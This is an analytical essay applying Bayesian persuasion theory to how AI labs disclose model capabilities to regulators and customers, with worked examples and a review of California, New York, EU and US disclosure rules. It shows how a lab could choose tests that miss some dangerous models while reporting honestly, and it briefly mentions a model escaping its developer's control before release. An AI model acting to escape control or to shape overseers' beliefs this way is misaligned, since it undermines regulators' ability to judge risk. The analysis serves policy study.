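# How much an AI lab should reveal about capabilities at each model release: what the theory of dynamic persuasion predicts

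## What labs disclose at a release, and how information persuades

Information design is the branch of economics that studies how someone who controls information should release it to influence another person's decision. Its dynamic version covers cases where the information comes out over several periods and the other person makes a new decision each time. AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, are in roughly this position. A lab tests a new model before outsiders can, learns what the model can do, and then chooses how much of that to disclose. Some months later it releases another model and chooses again.

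No published model appears to cover this sequence of disclosure choices in full. Any prediction about labs has to combine results that economists proved for other settings, the best known of which concerns a prosecutor and a judge.

### What comes out with a new model

The main document is the system card, a report on a model's abilities and safeguards that the lab publishes with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Much of it consists of capability findings, or what the lab has learned about what its model can do. For instance, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable capability. On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past screening, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

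Anthropic then uses such findings to judge whether the model has crossed its thresholds. It treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, while admitting that this is "difficult to say with full confidence". It judges that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon, but even as the best-informed party, it is somewhat uncertain about this too.

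OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released in November, has chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, with separate evaluations for the danger levels that OpenAI calls High and Critical. Labs sometimes report that a model has reached one of these levels. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel during expert-led testing and built working exploits for them.

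Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models, on a schedule separate from its model releases. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) says that Anthropic used the August 2026 report to reveal an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the company has no plans to release that model. Anthropic disclosed the lapse described in that headline in the same risk report.

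Here, an observer is anyone outside the lab who acts on what it discloses. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that regulators, researchers and the businesses that deploy models all use published evaluations as evidence. Of the nine model providers they examined, seven published quantitative safety metrics and six compared one version with another. None gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model on sale was the one it had documented. Lawmakers also read these disclosures. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, pressed Anthropic for details missing from its account of some security incidents, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered.

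A few observers see more than the public does, and sooner. The biosecurity group SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own attacks with the model's cyber safeguards switched off (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

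In the public version of its February 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would expose commercially sensitive material without enough public benefit to justify it. Some outside reviewers can read material withheld from the public. The evaluation group METR had access to five passages missing from the public text of another Anthropic report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

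Omissions are a harder problem than redactions because readers can't see that anything is missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi praised Anthropic for telling the public alarming things it did not have to disclose, but only if it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The economic theory addresses how an observer should reason about a disclosure that someone else has chosen.

### A regulator, a threshold and a belief

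A small example illustrates most of the theory. Suppose a lab is about to release a model that may have crossed a danger threshold, such as being able to break into well-defended networks unaided. Economists call this uncertain fact the state. The regulator's belief is the probability it assigns to the model having crossed the threshold. Its belief before the lab discloses anything, called the prior, is 0.6. The lab has the same prior because it has not yet run its tests.

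The regulator allows the release if its belief that the model is dangerous is at most a cutoff of 0.4, and restricts it otherwise. This cutoff would follow, for instance, if the regulator considered releasing a dangerous model one and a half times as bad as holding back a harmless one, with losses of 3 and 2. At a belief of 0.4, allowing the release has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and restricting it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the regulator is indifferent. We assume it then allows the release. The lab wants approval whether or not the model is dangerous.

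Real decisions are more complicated, partly because a release need not be all or nothing. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, one for everybody, with strong safeguards, and the other for approved organisations. But two options are enough to show how the mechanism works.

The regulator revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

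belief after a report = (chance of that report if the model has crossed × prior belief) ÷ (overall chance of that report)

Suppose the regulator starts with a belief of 0.6 that a model is past the threshold, and a test sounds an alarm for 80% of models past the threshold and, by mistake, for 10% of those short of it. The overall chance of an alarm is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. After an alarm, the regulator's belief rises to (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ 0.52, or about 0.923. The chance of no alarm is 0.48, in which case the belief falls to (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ 0.48 = 0.25.

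The average of these beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.52 × 0.923 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.6, which is the prior. The average belief after a disclosure must always equal the belief before it, because an observer who expected to be reassured on average should already be reassured. A lab therefore cannot plan to lower the regulator's belief on average, and if its disclosures reassure the regulator in some cases, they must alarm it in others.

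The lab can choose how to spread the regulator's beliefs around that average, which affects its chance of approval. If it never discloses anything, the belief stays at 0.6 and the regulator always restricts. If it discloses the state in full, the belief drops to 0 in the 40% of cases where the model is below the threshold, and the regulator approves only in those cases. With the imperfect test, the regulator approves whenever no alarm sounds, which happens 48% of the time, so the lab does better with this test than with a perfect one.

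### The best plan for one release

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far this can go. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must report the outcome honestly. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent and how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

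The lab's problem has the same structure, except that the lab wants the regulator's belief to be low. The solution applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to new numbers. The imperfect test has two drawbacks for the lab. Its false alarms prevent the approval of harmless models, and when no alarm sounds, the belief falls to 0.25, which is lower than the regulator requires. The lab would do better with a plan that raises no false alarms and misses just enough dangerous models that good news leaves the belief at exactly 0.4.

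Call the two possible reports "clear" and "flagged". The lab flags only models that have crossed, so the belief after "flagged" is 1. The belief after "clear" is to be 0.4. If q is the overall chance of "clear", the averaging rule requires

0.4 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 0.6

which gives 0.6 × q = 0.4, and so q = 2/3. The regulator approves two releases in three.

It remains to find how often the lab must call a dangerous model clear. Models short of the threshold make up 0.4 of all cases, and every one of them gets a "clear". The other 2/3 − 0.4 = 4/15 has to come from models past the threshold, which make up 0.6 of all cases. Dividing 4/15 by 0.6 gives 4/9. The whole plan, then, is to report "clear" for every model that has not crossed and for four in nine of those that have. With 90 such models the numbers come out whole:

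| | "Clear" | "Flagged" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not crossed | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Has crossed | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Of the 60 models with a "clear" report, 24 (40%) are dangerous. The regulator can calculate this as well as the lab can, and it still approves them.

No other plan gives the lab a higher chance of approval. When the regulator approves, its belief is at most 0.4; otherwise it is at most 1. If the regulator approves with probability q, its average belief is therefore at most 0.4 × q + (1 − q). That average has to be 0.6, so q cannot be more than 2/3.

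The regulator gains nothing from the lab's best plan. With no disclosure, it restricts every release, including the harmless 40%, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Under the lab's best plan, it approves two thirds of releases, of which 40% are dangerous, for an expected loss of 2/3 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.8. Full disclosure would reduce the loss to zero. A regulator that could commit in advance to a stricter cutoff would do better, because the lab would have to reveal more to win approval, but in this model the regulator does what looks best after reading the report.

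No lab would decide at random whether to flag a dangerous model, but a set of tests that misses four in nine of the models past the threshold, and never raises a false alarm, has the same effect even if the lab publishes every result faithfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the choice of what to investigate and the choice of how coarsely to report it as equivalent. A rule that labs must publish their results is therefore not enough, because labs can still choose which tests to run. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, an early proposal for labs to share information with the British government, Mulani and Whittlestone raised the related worry that such a scheme might discourage labs from running evaluations that could reveal risks.

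### The concave envelope

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show how to read the answer off a graph, a method that works for much messier problems than this one. The horizontal axis shows the observer's belief, and the vertical axis shows the lab's payoff if the observer acts on that belief. In the running example, this curve, called v, is a step function that equals 1 for beliefs from 0 to 0.4 and 0 for beliefs above 0.4.

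A disclosure plan, meaning a rule fixed before the results are known for what the lab will say after each possible result, splits the prior into several beliefs. With two of them, the lab's expected payoff lies on the straight line between two points of the curve, at the place directly above the prior. The best plan uses the line that passes highest there. Doing this for every possible prior traces out a new curve, V, the lowest concave curve that never dips below v. (A concave curve is one that never sags beneath a straight line drawn between two of its points.) Kamenica and Gentzkow call it the concave closure, and other economists call it the concave envelope. As a formula, for a prior p,

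V(p) = the largest value of q × v(a) + (1 − q) × v(b), over all a, b and q for which q × a + (1 − q) × b = p

where a and b are the two beliefs the plan can produce and q is the chance of the first. The condition at the end is the averaging rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that it is the only restriction: for any spread of beliefs with the right average, there is some disclosure plan that produces it.

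In the running example, the envelope is flat at 1 for beliefs up to 0.4, then falls in a straight line to 0 at a belief of 1. At a belief of 0.6, its height is (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 2/3, as before. The lab's best plan produces the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping line, 0.4 and 1.

The gap between the two curves is what the lab gains from disclosing well. At a prior of 0.3 there is no gap, because the regulator would approve anyway and the lab can do no better than keep quiet. Disclosure helps the lab when the observer is not already inclined to do what the lab wants and a little bad news would not change what the observer does. Both conditions hold at 0.6, where the regulator is already restricting the release and could do nothing further if it became more worried.

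The shape of v matters just as much when the observer's response is gradual, as an investor's might be. The lab does best to disclose nothing if v is concave throughout, and everything if v is convex throughout. In this theory, how much a lab should reveal therefore depends on who is reading and what they would do without the disclosure.

### Commitment, evidence and cheap talk

All of this depends on commitment, meaning that the lab is bound to follow its disclosure plan after it sees the result. In the prosecutor's case, American law requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow also point to clinical trials, which must be registered before any patients are enrolled. A lab partly commits itself when it promises in advance to publish what its tests find. Anthropic has committed to regularly evaluating its models against thresholds for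 catastrophic risk and publishing the findings, though it may leave out some of the more laborious investigations for models that do not advance the frontier.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed a different situation in 1981, the disclosure of verifiable evidence. The lab has made no promise and can withhold findings but cannot fake them, so what it shows is true but may be incomplete.

In cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed in a 1982 paper, the lab can say anything without penalty and the regulator cannot check it. A lab that wants approval in every case would therefore always say "clear". The regulator would learn nothing from this, so its belief would stay at 0.6 and it would restrict the release.

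Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender does at least as well with commitment as with any other form of communication, so the lab's chance of approval cannot exceed 2/3.

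## Setting up the problem for a real lab

The two-thirds limit applies to a lab that releases one model and wants one regulator to think it harmless. Real labs' situations are more complicated, so an analyst has to make several choices before applying any theorem to them. Public facts determine most of these choices, but the right choice often depends on the observer.

### The observer and its decision

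Anyone can read a system card, but a cutoff applies to one observer's decision, so the analysis has to start with one observer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful way to separate the recipients. It proposes that only governments learn about a model's architecture and upcoming training runs, while evidence of dangerous capabilities also goes to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. These recipients differ in what they can do with a finding. A government can delay a release, whereas another developer can mostly just adjust its own precautions.

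The observer should have a relevant decision to make. California's Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries from labs, but a lab does not need its approval to release a model. The US federal government is a better match for the regulator in the running example. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of government-vetted organisations. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) reports that OpenAI added that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

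The analyst also has to consider what the observer knows from other sources. If a regulator has already received the full test results in private, a public system card will hardly change its beliefs, so a theory of persuasion by system card does not apply to that regulator.

A lab generally wants a regulator to think its model's dangerous capabilities are low and a customer to think its useful capabilities are high. Sometimes these are the same capability. Suppose a security firm wants a model that can break into well-defended networks unaided, so that it can test its clients' defences. It too starts with a belief of 0.6 that the model can do this, and it buys if its belief is at least 0.8. The method from the running example works with the axis reversed. The lab reports "capable" for every model that has the ability and for just enough of the others to leave the firm's belief at 0.8:

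0.8 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 0.6

This gives q = 0.75, so the firm buys three times in four. The reversal also changes which report leaves no doubt. For the regulator it was "flagged", which only dangerous models received, and for the customer it is "not capable". In both cases the lab is exact about bad news and vague about the news it wants people to believe. If customers and regulators read the same page, the lab has to trade off persuading one group against persuading the other.

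### Whether the state changes, and whether the observer can change its mind

If the state is a fact about one finished model, it is roughly fixed, and an observer who learns it once usually has no need to ask again. But further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use can make an old risk report out of date, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter is part of the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that AI companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page explains.

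If the state is instead a fact about the lab's best model, it changes over time, mostly in one direction. The same chapter requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. In the theory's terms, this is an estimate of how fast the state changes. An observer who knows this estimate should grow more worried between releases even if the lab discloses nothing.

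The possibility of undoing a decision affects the cutoff itself. The regulator's cutoff of 0.4 came from a loss of 3 for releasing a dangerous model and 2 for holding back a harmless one. Suppose now that the truth will come out after a quarter of the model's commercial life, whatever the regulator does. Holding back a harmless model until then costs a quarter of 2, or 0.5. If the regulator can withdraw a dangerous model at that point, releasing it costs a quarter of 3, or 0.75. At a belief of p, the regulator is indifferent when

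0.75 × p = 0.5 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.4, as before. But if nobody can undo the release, the full loss of 3 stands:

3 × p = 0.5 × (1 − p)

Now p = 1/7, or about 0.14. With a prior of 0.6, the lab's best chance of immediate approval falls from 2/3 to (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 1/7) = 7/15, or about 47%. These numbers extend the running example and do not come from a published model, but in general, an observer who expects to learn more soon should demand stronger reassurance before doing something permanent.

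A lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as Anthropic had to in June. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a company should take if a model's risks prove unacceptable. Once a lab has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back. Two releases with identical test results can therefore call for different cutoffs. Other observers also differ in what they can undo, since a customer can cancel a subscription but a rival cannot unlearn which abilities are achievable.

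### Whether outsiders can check the findings

A lab can prove that its model can break into a network by having it do so in front of a witness. Proving that it can't is much harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The Code requires a safety margin partly for this reason. A lab that wants approval would prefer to withhold the findings it could most easily prove.

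How much an observer can check also depends on who the observer is. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed nine providers and found that members of the public can check little. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most advanced general-purpose models, can check more. Under the Code, it receives at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it can request additional ones. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to an existing one. Companies normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

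Laws against false statements make some unverifiable claims more credible. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million, for which a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a lab with a valuable release at stake, though damage to its reputation might.

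Lying is only one way to mislead. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four ways. A company can influence what research takes place, control who sees it, shape how credible it seems, or avoid acknowledging the risk. A duty to publish results honestly does not prevent a company from influencing what research takes place.

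### What obliges a lab to report

In the theory, a committed lab has decided, before it knows the results, which tests it will run and what it will publish after each outcome. Real obligations may fix both or only one of these, or may only require the lab to publish something.

The labs' own safety frameworks came first. In these documents, a lab sets out its danger thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects the passages in leading companies' public documents that bear on each safety measure in a draft of the Code. A lab can promise both testing and publication, as Anthropic does. But a lab can also rewrite its own framework, so a purely voluntary promise binds it only to the extent that breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

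California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gave these documents legal force (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable public accountability. The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

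SB 53 therefore requires a lab to publish information under listed headings, but lets the lab choose its tests. This puts the lab in a position close to that of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. The disclosure rules would not obviously stop a lab from writing into its framework a test that misses four in nine dangerous models, as long as the lab did not misdescribe the test.

The commitment is also looser than the theory assumes. A summary can be coarse, and the duty covers only assessments that the framework calls for, so a lab does not have to publish results from extra tests. It may redact trade secrets and details that bear on security, though it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. It can change the framework after seeing a result, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

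New York's RAISE Act will do much the same as California's SB 53 from 1 January 2027, requiring labs to publish information and setting roughly what it must cover. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats most of California's wording, but a framework must describe "in detail" how the lab handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the lab approaches it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits, which might have put some pressure on labs' choice of tests.

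The EU's rules go furthest on testing. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code commit to evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for abilities nobody has thought to look for. Under that standard, a test that missed four in nine dangerous models would be hard to defend if better tests existed. Before putting a model on the market, the company must write a Model Report containing all the evaluation results relevant to the model's most serious risks, along with how it ran and scored the tests. It must also explain why it considers those risks acceptable and what conditions would change that judgement. The company must normally send the report to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends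 an interim version.

The Code partly fixes the tests and closely specifies what companies report to the AI Office. It requires much less disclosure to the public, for whom companies publish summaries "as necessary". Signing is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, get access to models and recall them, so it does not have to rely on what a lab chooses to report.

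In the United States, the federal arrangement provides for testing but not publication. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any reading that would authorise a mandatory licence, and it creates no duty to publish anything. It sets up no equivalent benchmark for biological capabilities.

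The administration has not published the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it finalised the text in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it then declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. If that is right, the government can learn about a model's cyber capabilities directly, and the lab has little left to persuade it with on that subject. The public still cannot tell which tests the government ran or what would count as passing.

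### When the lab learns and when it discloses

So far each release has stood for one period, in which the lab learns something and then discloses it. In practice, a lab may use a model internally well before releasing it, sometimes to help build the next model. The lab may have no plans to release the model at all, as with the one Anthropic revealed in August 2026. An observer who reads about the newest public model then learns about an older state than the one the lab knows.

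Most of the legal duties nevertheless begin with release. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which excludes a lab's own use. The definition also excludes access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. An August 2025 draft had a heading for publishing internal-use assessments, according to the outline in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025). Under the final law, large developers instead send summaries of any such assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. New York also exempts reports on internal-use risk from disclosure, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI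 has called for mandatory incident reporting and greater visibility into internal deployments.

There is a good case against tying transparency to releases. Labs are usually in a rush to get a model out, so any work required before release will be done quickly and perhaps badly, by safety researchers who could have used the time better. Much of the danger may also come before release, since a thief can steal a model, or the model could escape its developer's control, while only employees have access to it. If the formal checks all happen at release, people inside and outside the lab may come to act as though the risk begins then.

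Labs could instead be required to report every quarter. The report could include any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than those on sale and that the lab has used internally for more than a set period. To limit the burden, the requirement could apply only above some level of capability, and labs could be allowed to delay reporting by a few months so that they would not have to reveal upcoming products. Requiring a report before internal use begins would catch risks sooner, but it would make the rush worse, and companies would resist describing models they had not announced.

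Release is still a convenient checkpoint because labs already test their models and write system cards then. A new requirement can be added to that process, whereas a separate process might be too hard to establish. Outsiders can also see when a model is released, but only the lab knows when its staff started using it. However, a duty that applies only at release gives a lab some reason to delay release, which could keep the most capable models inside the lab, where the fewest people can examine them.

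The quarterly proposal seems better for informing observers, but it often means judging a later model by findings about an earlier one. That works if capabilities rise slowly and safeguards have enough margin for, say, the models the lab might train in the next six months. If progress speeds up, the reports have to come more often.

Current law already mixes the two approaches. The Code requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market, unless their capabilities have not changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. California uses confidential summaries. Neither gives the public a regular account of models that labs have not released. Anthropic voluntarily provides some of this in its risk reports.

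A lab that discloses only at release controls when observers learn something, because it chooses the release date. If a release is delayed, observers cannot easily tell whether the project is slow or the lab has found something awkward. When a lab reports on a fixed calendar, observers can learn something from a missing report. An analyst should therefore count periods by reporting dates where a calendar applies, and include the lab's choice of release date in the model where disclosure comes only with a release.

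### Matching the answers to a result

These answers determine which of the theory's results apply. If the observer is the AI Office and the model runs on the lab's own computers, the lab wants the dangerous capability to look low, the state rises over time, the Office can reverse its decision, and the lab has strong obligations to report. If the observer is a member of the public reading a system card in California, the lab must publish something but can largely choose what, so the truth probably lies between the results for a lab with commitment and those for a lab without it.

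The table below has no column for the direction of the lab's interest because changing it only reverses the axis. In the third row, the minimal disclosure policy is to reveal only as much as is needed to give the lab the best chance of getting the decision it wants now, and nothing if it would get that decision anyway.

| Is the lab committed to a disclosure plan? | Can the observer check the findings? | State | Observer's decision | Kind of result that applies |
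|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The plan ensures honest reports | Fixed | Made once | Kamenica and Gentzkow's best plan for one release |
| Yes | The plan ensures honest reports | Fixed | Made afresh at each release | Repeated persuasion: disclose once, then stay silent |
| Yes | The plan ensures honest reports | Rises over time | Made afresh at each release | Conditions under which the minimal disclosure policy is best |
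| Yes | The plan ensures honest reports | Either | Permanent once made | Persuasion about when to act, where the timing of news matters |
| No | Yes, and it knows the lab has them | Either | Either | Grossman and Milgrom's results, in which silence looks like bad news |
| No | Yes, but it does not know which tests the lab ran | Either | Either | Selective reporting, in which silence can hide bad news |
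| No | No | Either | Made once | Cheap talk |
| No | No, or only later | Either | Made afresh at each release | Reputation as a partial substitute for commitment |

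## When capability stays the same between releases

Some capability findings remain true for several releases. Suppose a lab keeps making one model family faster and cheaper, and the state is whether that family can give real help with making a weapon. The updates do not change the answer, and the lab has committed to a disclosure plan that covers all of them. The plan could have the lab disclose what it knows at the first release, spread the disclosure over several releases, or withhold it. The best plan depends mainly on whether the observer makes a new decision at each release or a single decision that it can put off.

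### An observer that decides afresh each time

Suppose the regulator with a prior of 0.6 and a cutoff of 0.4 decides separately whether to allow or restrict each of three releases. It considers only the current release, so it never restricts one it would otherwise allow just to force the lab to disclose more. *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2018) notes that this kind of assumption suits a succession of short-lived decision-makers, or a large number of them. It probably describes a crowd of customers better than an experienced regulator, which might bargain.

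The lab does best to disclose only at the first release, using the plan that would be best for a single release. This plan leaves the regulator's belief at 0.4 with probability 2/3 and at 1 with probability 1/3. At the next two releases the regulator learns nothing new, so it keeps the same belief and repeats its decision. The table compares this plan with some others.

| Plan | Chance of approval at release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Expected approvals |
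|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclose everything at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Stay silent, then use the one-release plan at release 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Publish the imperfect test first, then persuade as well as possible | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.57 |
| Use the one-release plan at the start, then stay silent | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 |

No gradual plan can beat 2.0. Whatever the lab discloses, the regulator's belief at each release must average 0.6 when calculated from the start. The proof of the two-thirds limit for one release used only that average, so the limit applies to each release separately. The one-time plan reaches the limit at all three releases, so it is also the best plan for a lab that values early approvals more than late ones.

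Gradual plans lose approvals in two ways. If the lab lowers the belief from 0.6 to 0.5 at the first release and to 0.4 at the second, the regulator restricts the first release and the lab gains nothing later in return. If the lab starts with the imperfect test, a good result lowers the belief to 0.25, which is lower than approval requires, and the lab cannot use the extra reduction to win approval in the cases where the result was bad.

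Outcomes vary widely around the average of 2.0 approvals, because the regulator approves all three releases with probability 2/3 and none with probability 1/3. As with a single release, the regulator gains nothing from the lab's disclosure.

The mathematics behind this result predates Bayesian persuasion. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked it out between 1965 and 1968 in research on arms control negotiations, as Aumann recounts in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In their basic model, two players with opposed interests play the same game repeatedly, and only one of them knows which game it is. The informed player can profit from its knowledge only by acting on it, but doing so reveals that knowledge to the other player.

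Renault (2018), in an encyclopedia chapter also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example with two equally likely states. The informed player earns nothing in the long run if it ignores its information, and also earns nothing if it reveals the state, because the opponent learns which move to make against it. But it can average 1 per round by making a first move that shifts the opponent's belief in one of the states from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, and then repeating that move forever. All the disclosure happens in the first round, and it is only partial.

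Aumann and Maschler proved that the most the informed player can secure in the long run is the height of the concave envelope at the prior. The curve under the envelope shows what the player could earn at each belief while revealing nothing more. The proof uses the fact that a belief confined between 0 and 1 cannot keep making sizeable moves forever. After enough rounds the belief has nearly settled, and from then on the informed player earns about what it would without revealing anything.

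The lab's problem differs from theirs because the lab's and the regulator's interests are not completely opposed, and the lab persuades through reports. The envelope still applies, and the result holds exactly for three releases as well as for infinitely many, because the lab's payoff at each release depends only on the regulator's belief at that release.

Renault and colleagues offer a more direct reason for the later silence. In their model, an advisor collects a fee whenever an investor invests. If the investor is already willing to invest, more information cannot raise today's fee, and the advisor could wait until tomorrow to reveal it. Disclosing nothing is therefore always among the advisor's best choices when the investor is already willing. The state in their model changes over time, but the same reasoning works when it is fixed.

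### News from outside, and a lab that is still learning

The one-time plan leaves the regulator exactly at its cutoff, so a little bad news from anyone else can make it refuse approval. Suppose that between the first two releases an independent group runs the imperfect test from the earlier example. If the regulator's belief is 0.4, the test would raise an alarm 38% of the time, moving that belief to 0.84. The lab could win back approval in some of these cases by disclosing more, but its overall chance of approval at the second release would still drop to 48%. The prediction that a lab will disclose once and then stay silent therefore applies to findings that outsiders cannot easily make for themselves.

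The plan also assumes that the lab knows the answer at the start. In *Persuading while Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) study a sender who gets the evidence gradually. In their two-period example, the observer starts out 50% sure that a product is good and will adopt it if at least 72% sure. The sender gets one test result in each period. The first is correct 75% of the time and the second 80% of the time.

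Using only the first result, the sender can get the observer to adopt 53% of the time. If it stays silent and then uses both results, it can do so 64% of the time. A sender that loses less than about 4.5% of the value of adoption by waiting should therefore disclose nothing at first. A very impatient sender should persuade as much as it can straight away, and one between these two cases should disclose something in the first period, but less than the maximum. So a lab might have a reason to say little at the first release even though the capability is fixed, because its better tests may not be finished.

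### An observer that can wait

Many important decisions happen only once, such as a regulator's choice between permanently licensing a model family and permanently banning it. Suppose the family is already on sale and sales continue until the regulator decides, so the lab gains from delay. For simplicity, the regulator's payoff is 1 for a right choice (banning a dangerous family or licensing a harmless one) and 0 for a wrong one. Both mistakes are now equally bad, so its cutoff is 0.5. Its prior is still 0.6, and each period of waiting lowers its payoff by 0.1.

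If the regulator chooses now, it bans the family and is right with probability 0.6. Waiting one period subtracts 0.1 from its payoff, so it will wait only if it expects to be right with probability at least 0.7 afterwards. The lab can get this delay by promising to publish the imperfect test, because a regulator that followed the result would be right with probability 0.84. The lab could also promise to reveal the truth with probability 1/4 and otherwise reveal nothing, because the regulator would then be right with probability 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7.

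The lab's usual persuasive report would not give the regulator a reason to wait for it. With a cutoff of 0.5, the report leaves the regulator's belief at 0.5 with probability 0.8 and at 1 with probability 0.2. The regulator would then be right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the same as without the report. A report that leaves an observer just barely willing to do what the lab wants has no value to that observer.

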